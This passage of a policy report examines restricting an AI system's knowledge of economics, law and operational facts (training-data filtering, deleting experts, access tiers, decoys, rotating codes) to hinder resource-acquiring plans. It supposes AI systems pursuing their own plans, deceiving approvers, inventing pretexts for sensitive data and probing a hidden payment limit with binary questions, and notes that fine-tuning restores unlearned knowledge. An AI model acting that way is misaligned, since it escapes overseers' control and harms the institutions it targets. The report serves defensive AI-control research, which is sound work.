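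*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, so that one training run could replace five runs on filtered data. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. When only some of the text was labeled, switching off modules removed the subjects far better than filtering did.

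In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked on models that other developers had already trained. These models contain many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The router selects some experts more often for dangerous text than for general text. The researchers copied the experts with the biggest difference, trained the model to send dangerous text to the copies, and then deleted the copies. A light round of unlearning removed some of the dangerous knowledge that remained. The table shows the Qwen3.5 model's scores on weapons-related biology questions, where guessing gets 25 per cent.

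| Version of the model | Before further training | After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Best of nine unlearning methods | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Deleted experts | 32.4% | 42.8% |

The original model scored 83.2 per cent, so ordinary fine-tuning undid most of the unlearning. Deleting the experts changed the model's general knowledge score by less than 3 points.

Localization methods would help a developer who can't label every passage about economics. But they also train the rest of the model to do well on ordinary text when the removable part is taken out. If that text includes newspapers, the rest of the model has to learn enough economics to predict them.

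### How institutional knowledge leaks in

None of these experiments removed economics or law, so applying their results to those subjects is extrapolation. Even within biology, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether findings from language models carry over to models trained on proteins.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when it targets a broad domain of knowledge than when it targets a narrow behaviour. This is encouraging for filtering economics and law, which are broad domains. However, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that their own filter worked because the knowledge was precise and came from a small share of documents. A section of the tax code fits that description quite well, but the idea that people respond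 to incentives is general and appears almost everywhere.

| Text a developer would probably keep | What a model could learn from it |
|---|---|
| A news report about a strike | Workers can gain by withholding something their employer needs |
| *The Merchant of Venice* | A party can escape a contract through its exact wording |
| The code of an online shop | Payment comes before delivery, and large refunds need approval |
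| A word problem about compound interest | Lenders charge for time |

In *The Merchant of Venice*, a bond entitles a moneylender to a pound of flesh, but he can't collect because it doesn't mention blood. A filter that looked for legal vocabulary might catch the trial scene. It would have more trouble with a story in which two children trade sweets, because the story can show how exchange works without using legal terms.

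A model can learn a surprising amount from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. Suppose a corpus has a trillion tokens and 5 per cent of them convey some economics or law. A filter that removes 98 per cent of those would leave a billion, as many as in 2,500 textbooks of 400,000 tokens each. Most would be passing mentions, so a model would learn much less from them than from the textbooks.

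The same filter would also discard a lot of harmless text. Shilov and colleagues report that when the Deep Ignorance classifier caught 98 per cent of its target text, only 44 per cent of what it flagged was on target. At those rates, the developer in this example would discard about 111 billion tokens, of which 62 billion would have nothing to do with economics or law. A strict filter, like the one that removed fields close to biology, would probably also have to remove history, politics and business news.

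A developer can keep most general economics and law out of the training data by including only chosen subjects, as the STEM AI proposal does. This excludes newspapers and novels, but some economics remains because mathematics textbooks often use examples about shops and loans.

### Rebuilding economics from game theory

A system trained only on mathematics might work out some economics for itself. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect each other, is an obvious starting point. Suppose two parties can share $100 if they reach an agreement. If they don't, the first gets $20 and the second gets $40. John Nash's bargaining solution gives the first party the amount x that maximises

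(x − 20) × (60 − x)

The first party gets $40 and the second gets $60. If the first party finds an alternative worth $40 instead of $20, its share rises to $50. A capable system could conclude, without ever having read about a negotiation, that it would gain by improving its own alternatives or worsening the other side's.

The developer could filter out game theory too, but biologists use it to explain fights between animals and computer scientists use it to design auctions. Removing it also wouldn't be enough, because a system can learn strategy by trial and error. The simple pricing programs described earlier learned to keep prices high without any economics.

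Law is much harder to rebuild, because no theorem implies that a company can own property or that a claim expires after six years. A system that had derived the bargaining solution still wouldn't know that the two parties could be a landlord and a tenant, or that a court might enforce their agreement. It would need some contact with real institutions to connect its theory to them, although a few emails might be enough for a very capable system.

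The medical experiments provide little evidence about this kind of reconstruction. Nobody can deduce the cause of botulism from general principles, whereas much of price theory follows from the assumption that people do the best they can with what they have. The filtered models were also far too small to work through a long derivation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter.

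### What useful work would be lost

An AI system trained without economics or law could still prove theorems and predict the strength of an alloy, but it would struggle to write payroll software, estimate the cost of a bridge, or explain the Great Depression. An AI system that assists engineers would also need some law, because safety codes and patents limit what engineers can build.

Some of the knowledge that filtering removes helps prevent harm. A model that doesn't know what fraud is can't warn a user about it, and a model trained without any law doesn't know which of its own plans are illegal. Filtering would not necessarily make the model harder to control. After Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model filtered by token removal refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. But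 small filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. By analogy, a model without law might learn to refuse every legal question but be unable to distinguish a tenant asking about a deposit from a swindler asking about a forged lease.

### The value of partial removal

Even a filter that lets some material through could make a resource-acquiring plan less likely to succeed, because small errors compound over the steps of a plan, as in the earlier model of missing knowledge. If a plan depends on applying 20 legal or commercial rules correctly, lowering accuracy on each from 98 to 90 per cent cuts the plan's chance of success from about 67 to 12 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a system that can check its work or look up the rules would lose less. However, the botulism answer suggests that a filtered model may not detect gaps in its knowledge, in which case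 it couldn't tell what to look up.

Filtering may also make a plan easier to detect. Rathi and Radford expect that an advanced model without the relevant knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length in writing, which gives monitoring software more to examine. For example, a filtered model might have to work out what a contract is before drafting a misleading one, which an ordinary model can do with hardly any visible preparation. This advantage depends on the model reasoning in text that somebody can read.

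## Choosing which level to restrict

Developers can filter out operational facts or whole subjects, but either filter lets some material through and discards things that honest users want. Officials have faced similar choices about power plants, scientific research and viruses, and some of their reasons also apply to AI systems.

### Where existing rules draw the line

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates American gas pipelines, hydroelectric dams and electricity transmission. After the September 2001 attacks, it removed tens of thousands of documents from public view. Staff selected documents by type. For example, they removed every oversized map because such maps often showed sensitive details.

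The permanent rule, FERC's *Critical Energy Infrastructure Information* (2003), was narrower. It left the general location of facilities public, although most commenters on this point objected. FERC reasoned that a terrorist could find most facilities from other public sources, such as government topographic maps, and that the public needed the locations to take part in environmental reviews. But the rule protected drawings that showed valves and piping or identified the control building. FERC was stricter about maps of the electricity grid. It didn't approve the routes of power lines, so the public had less need for those maps.

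The definition in FERC's *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020) covers "specific engineering, vulnerability, or detailed design information" that could help someone plan an attack, but not information that only gives a general location. Most outsiders who want protected details must explain why their work requires them and whether other information would be enough.

National Security Decision Directive 189 protects general science from restriction. President Reagan issued it in 1985 as the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, not the design and production of particular products. Under the directive, these results should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and an agency must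 classify them to control them for national security.

The Soviet bloc was collecting American research at the time, but a National Academy of Sciences study had concluded that universities and open publication contributed little to the loss of technology. The directive also held that American science needed a free exchange of ideas. The Defense Department has since reaffirmed the policy, according to FAS, a research group. However, the Congressional Research Service's *“Sensitive But Unclassified” Information and Other Controls* describes how agencies used special labels and contract clauses to restrict more unclassified research after 2001.

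Arvin Quist's chapter *Subjective and Objective Secrets* helps explain why specific and general information need different treatment. A subjective secret is somebody's choice, such as the date of an invasion. It takes only a few words to pass on, but an adversary can't discover it independently. An objective secret is a fact of nature or a technical method, which other experts can find for themselves. Quist quotes L. N. Ridenour, who told a Senate committee in 1946 that nobody could find out a number he had thought of and kept to himself, but that other people could work out how much uranium a bomb needs even if he refused to disclose it.

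A password is a subjective secret, while general theory is more like an objective one, because a capable system might rediscover it. Rule text is harder to classify because somebody chose the wording and can amend it, but it isn't secret. A loophole in a published rule is like an objective secret, since a careful enough reader can find it.

American trade secret law and FERC's rule protect opposite kinds of information. Trade secret law covers production methods, which rivals could discover independently, but not a secret bid or a product's launch date. Quist suggests that companies can guard short-lived facts themselves because few people need to know them, whereas a production method has to stay secret for years among many employees. By the same reasoning, an AI developer might leave the protection of some operational facts to the banks and offices that control them.

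The most recent proposal, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts biological data into five levels by what an AI model could learn from them. The vast majority would be at the lowest level, with no restrictions. The next level covers data that show general patterns in the genomes of certain viruses, and the highest covers data on variants more dangerous than the natural ones. The rules would apply only to newly created data. At the higher levels, users would need approval and would work inside a secure computing environment.

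Bloomfield and colleagues cite two biological models that performed worse on tasks about viruses after their developers left viral data out of the training set. But they concede that they would need to revise their levels if models could infer dangerous properties from large amounts of more ordinary data. Some models already predict how successful a virus will be from its genetic sequence alone.

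Apart from trade secret law, these rules mostly restrict specific information and leave general knowledge open. One reason is that FERC could not remove engineering from a terrorist's education. An AI developer, by contrast, can choose what goes into a new model's training data, so withholding general theory is a realistic option. The precedents are therefore better evidence about the drawbacks of secrecy than about which knowledge an AI system needs.

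### Four tests for any item

A developer can ask four questions about any item, whether it is a textbook chapter or an account number:

1. Does a resource-acquiring plan need it?
2. Can the system infer it?
3. Can the system obtain it elsewhere?
4. What useful work would be lost without it?

*America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004), which summarizes the RAND study described earlier, proposes similar questions for government maps. The Federal Geographic Data Committee's *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005) arranges these questions in a sequence. An agency may restrict a map only if it would help an attacker, its sensitive content isn't available elsewhere, and the security risk of releasing it outweighs the public benefit. The guidelines warn that security advisers tend to overestimate the risk and overlook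 alternative sources. The National Academies' *Geospatial Data Governance Policies and Procedures* (2025) still presents the sequence as a model for airports.

Neither framework has a separate test for inference, although the guidelines note that combining datasets creates special difficulties. FERC's rule comes closer because it requires a company that submits protected details to also separate out, where feasible, any information that could reasonably be expected to lead to them.

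The first three tests can be combined in a rough formula. Let n be the share of plans that would fail without the item, i the chance that the system infers it, and g the chance that it obtains the item elsewhere. If those two chances are independent, withholding the item stops this share of plans:

B = n × (1 − i) × (1 − g)

If either i or g is close to 1, the restriction achieves almost nothing, however important the item is. The developer then has to weigh B against the answer to the fourth question.

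### Arguments for each restriction

Most honest users won't miss operational facts, and a developer can often separate them from the surrounding text. The thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank understood correspondent banking and failed mostly over operational details. However, a filter often removes details that the model would barely have learned anyway, and a planner that lacks one bank's details may be able to infer them, find them in an email or try another bank. The case for restricting operational facts is strongest for random secrets, and for restrictions that also cover the files a system sees while working.

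The main argument for restricting general theory is that a system uses it to decide what else to look for. A system that doesn't know that companies act through signatories has no reason to look for a signatory's name, even if it can read the company's email. General theory also applies to every target and rarely goes out of date. Hubinger's STEM AI would lack most of it.

But a system can pick up theory from ordinary writing, and simple programs have found profitable pricing and tax strategies without it, once somebody had set up the search. Removing theory would also probably make a system less useful than removing either of the other two levels. How much less depends on how much the system deals with people. A theorem prover would work almost as well without theory, while an office assistant would be nearly useless.

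The third option is to restrict rule text, where a system searches for loopholes. A system cannot derive a statute's wording from theory, and more than half of the 36 tax strategies described earlier depended on it. Statutes may also be fairly easy to filter, since governments publish them in official collections with a recognisable format. A developer could leave out those collections and keep the economics textbooks.

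However, court decisions and commentaries quote the same provisions, and a user can paste a statute into a prompt. A system without the text of the rules is also more likely to break the law by accident, as the vending agent nearly did with its onion contract.

A developer can instead limit what a system can access and do, whatever it knows, for example by requiring a person's approval before it spends money. The argument for this is that restrictions on knowledge can be undone. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes the problem in biology, where other people can train a filtered model on withheld data that is still on the web. A model's knowledge of economics would be even easier to restore.

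A spending limit applies whether a plan is based on a textbook or a stolen password. But the limit has to work every time, and the person who approves spending can be careless or deceived. If the limit failed, a system that lacked the necessary knowledge would still be at a disadvantage, which is a reason to restrict knowledge as well. Luuk's position paper calls for limits on both knowledge and control.

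Controlling who may use a system is a separate measure. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiered access, with checks that each user is legitimate. Those checks can keep out a malicious user, but they don't constrain a system that starts pursuing its own plan while a legitimate user is logged in.

### Three systems compared

The four tests give different results for different systems. Three examples are a materials-design model with no network access, an assistant that drafts returns and advice for a tax advisory firm, and an auditor that checks smart contracts for flaws before their developers release them.

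| Level | Materials-design model | Tax-drafting assistant | Smart-contract auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| General theory | Withhold most of it: the model can't look it up, and designing alloys needs little of it | Keep it: the assistant must recognise a transaction with no business purpose | Keep it: some flaws are economic, such as a price that one customer can move |
| Rule text | Withhold all but technical standards: company law has no bearing on an alloy's strength | Keep it: the assistant can't apply a tax code it doesn't know | Supply the client's code: the auditor can't check a program it can't read |
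| Operational facts | Withhold them: names and accounts contribute nothing to the design | Supply one client's facts at a time: a return needs them, but not other clients' files | Supply market data but no keys: the size of a market affects the risk, and an audit needs no control of funds |

The materials model is the best candidate for removing general theory. A plan would need the theory, the model can't download it, and little useful work depends on it. The main weakness is that a very capable model might derive some economics from game theory, though it would still lack the law needed to apply that economics. The developer can supply a table of metal prices, so the model can compare costs without knowing how markets set prices. The model would be worse at judging whether a new alloy infringes a patent, but a lawyer could check that.

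For the tax assistant, withholding either theory or rule text would remove the skills the firm is paying for. The developer can instead limit which operational facts the assistant sees together. An assistant with access to every client's file could look for people to take both sides of a scheme like the straddle, but one that sees only a single file can't. This separation would also hinder legitimate planning for a married couple or a group of companies, which requires several files at once. The firm could make exceptions for clients who have asked for joint advice.

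Restricting knowledge helps least with the smart-contract auditor, because it has to understand how attacks work and most of the relevant facts are public anyway. Auditing a contract before release gives some protection, since the contract holds no money to steal yet and the developers can fix a flaw before they publish the code and customers deposit funds. But the same flaw may exist in other contracts that already hold money, so limiting the auditor's ability to send transactions probably matters more than restricting what it can learn.

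### When the system can look things up

Giving a system a search tool changes the third test, and therefore the value of restricting each level. All the numbers in the table below are invented. Without a network, the system has a 5 per cent chance of obtaining each item elsewhere. With a search tool, the chance rises to 99 per cent for published items and 10 per cent for private ones. The last two columns give B, the share of plans that the restriction stops.

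| Item withheld | Plans that need it | Chance of inferring it | B without a network | B with a search tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General theory of credit and contract | 80% | 40% | 46% | 0.5% |
| A section of a tax code | 40% | 0% | 38% | 0.4% |
| An unpublished approval limit | 30% | 70% | 9% | 8% |
| A random password | 50% | 0% | 48% | 45% |

Withholding theory or rule text is worthwhile in this example only while the system is offline. The table overstates the change for theory, because a system can find a textbook without learning the subject. Still, a developer who gives the materials model a web browser can no longer rely on its ignorance of economics. Giving it a fixed library of chemistry papers instead would preserve more of the protection and probably most of the browser's usefulness.

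A developer could also adapt FERC's procedure for people who request protected information. An agent would have to state which task requires a fact and why nothing less sensitive would do. Separate software or a person would then check that explanation against the task. This would be slow for routine work, and a deceptive agent could make up a plausible reason, but it would at least create a record of what the agent asked for.

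Sometimes the agent can use a fact without seeing it. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend secure research environments in which scientists send their code to the data and receive only checked results. An office's payment software could similarly show an agent whether a particular payment needs a second signature without revealing the approval limit.

That hides the limit only from an agent that can't ask many questions. Suppose the limit is a multiple of $100, up to $100,000. Ten well-chosen questions are enough to find it among the 1,000 possible values, because each answer halves the range. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest capping how much data each user can request in a given period. The payment software could answer questions only about bills that the office has received, so that the agent couldn't choose its own test amounts.

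### Changing a fact instead of hiding it

Quist points out that a government can change its invasion date if the enemy learns it. Many operational facts have the same advantage. Suppose an office changes an access code every T days, and a planner who learns the code at a random point in the cycle needs d days to prepare before using it. If d is less than T, the chance that the code still works is

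1 − d/T

With ten days of preparation, the chance is 89 per cent if the office changes the code every 90 days, 67 per cent if it changes it every 30 days, and zero if it changes it every week. The calculation assumes that the planner can't learn the new code. Intruders who remain inside a network, as the Bangladesh Bank thieves did for months, may see every change. Frequent changes also annoy the staff, who may start writing the code on their desks.

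Randomizing a fact can protect it even from someone who knows how the institution works, as random assignment did for new Social Security numbers. Suppose a company has eight managers who can approve a large payment, and it sends each payment to one of them at random. If a planner has deceived one manager, the payment has a one-in-eight chance of reaching that manager. The company could publish all eight names and the selection method without making the choice predictable. It would lose some efficiency, because a randomly chosen manager may know less about the supplier than the usual one.

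The Federal Geographic Data Committee also advises agencies to consider changing data before restricting access, but this means altering only the published map, by removing sensitive details or making them less precise. That may be the best available option for a dam, because its location can't be changed. A person who finds an older map or visits the site can still recover the missing detail.

The developer of an AI system usually can't change or randomize other organisations' facts, so that is up to the banks and offices that a plan might target. Neither the developer nor these organisations can change general theory. Rule text is in between. A legislature can't hide a statute but can amend it, although this takes longer than changing a password and may leave a similar loophole open. Ridenour favoured "security by achievement" for science, meaning a country should stay ahead of its rivals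 instead of relying on concealment. Tax authorities that use AI to find and close loopholes before advisers find them would follow much the same strategy.

Institutions can also plant false facts. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest adding decoy records to sensitive datasets, so that anyone who accesses one triggers an alert. A company could list four unused account numbers beside each real one in a file that its normal payment software never reads. A planner who couldn't tell them apart would have an 80 per cent chance of picking a decoy on the first attempt. The company would have to keep its own staff from using the file by mistake.
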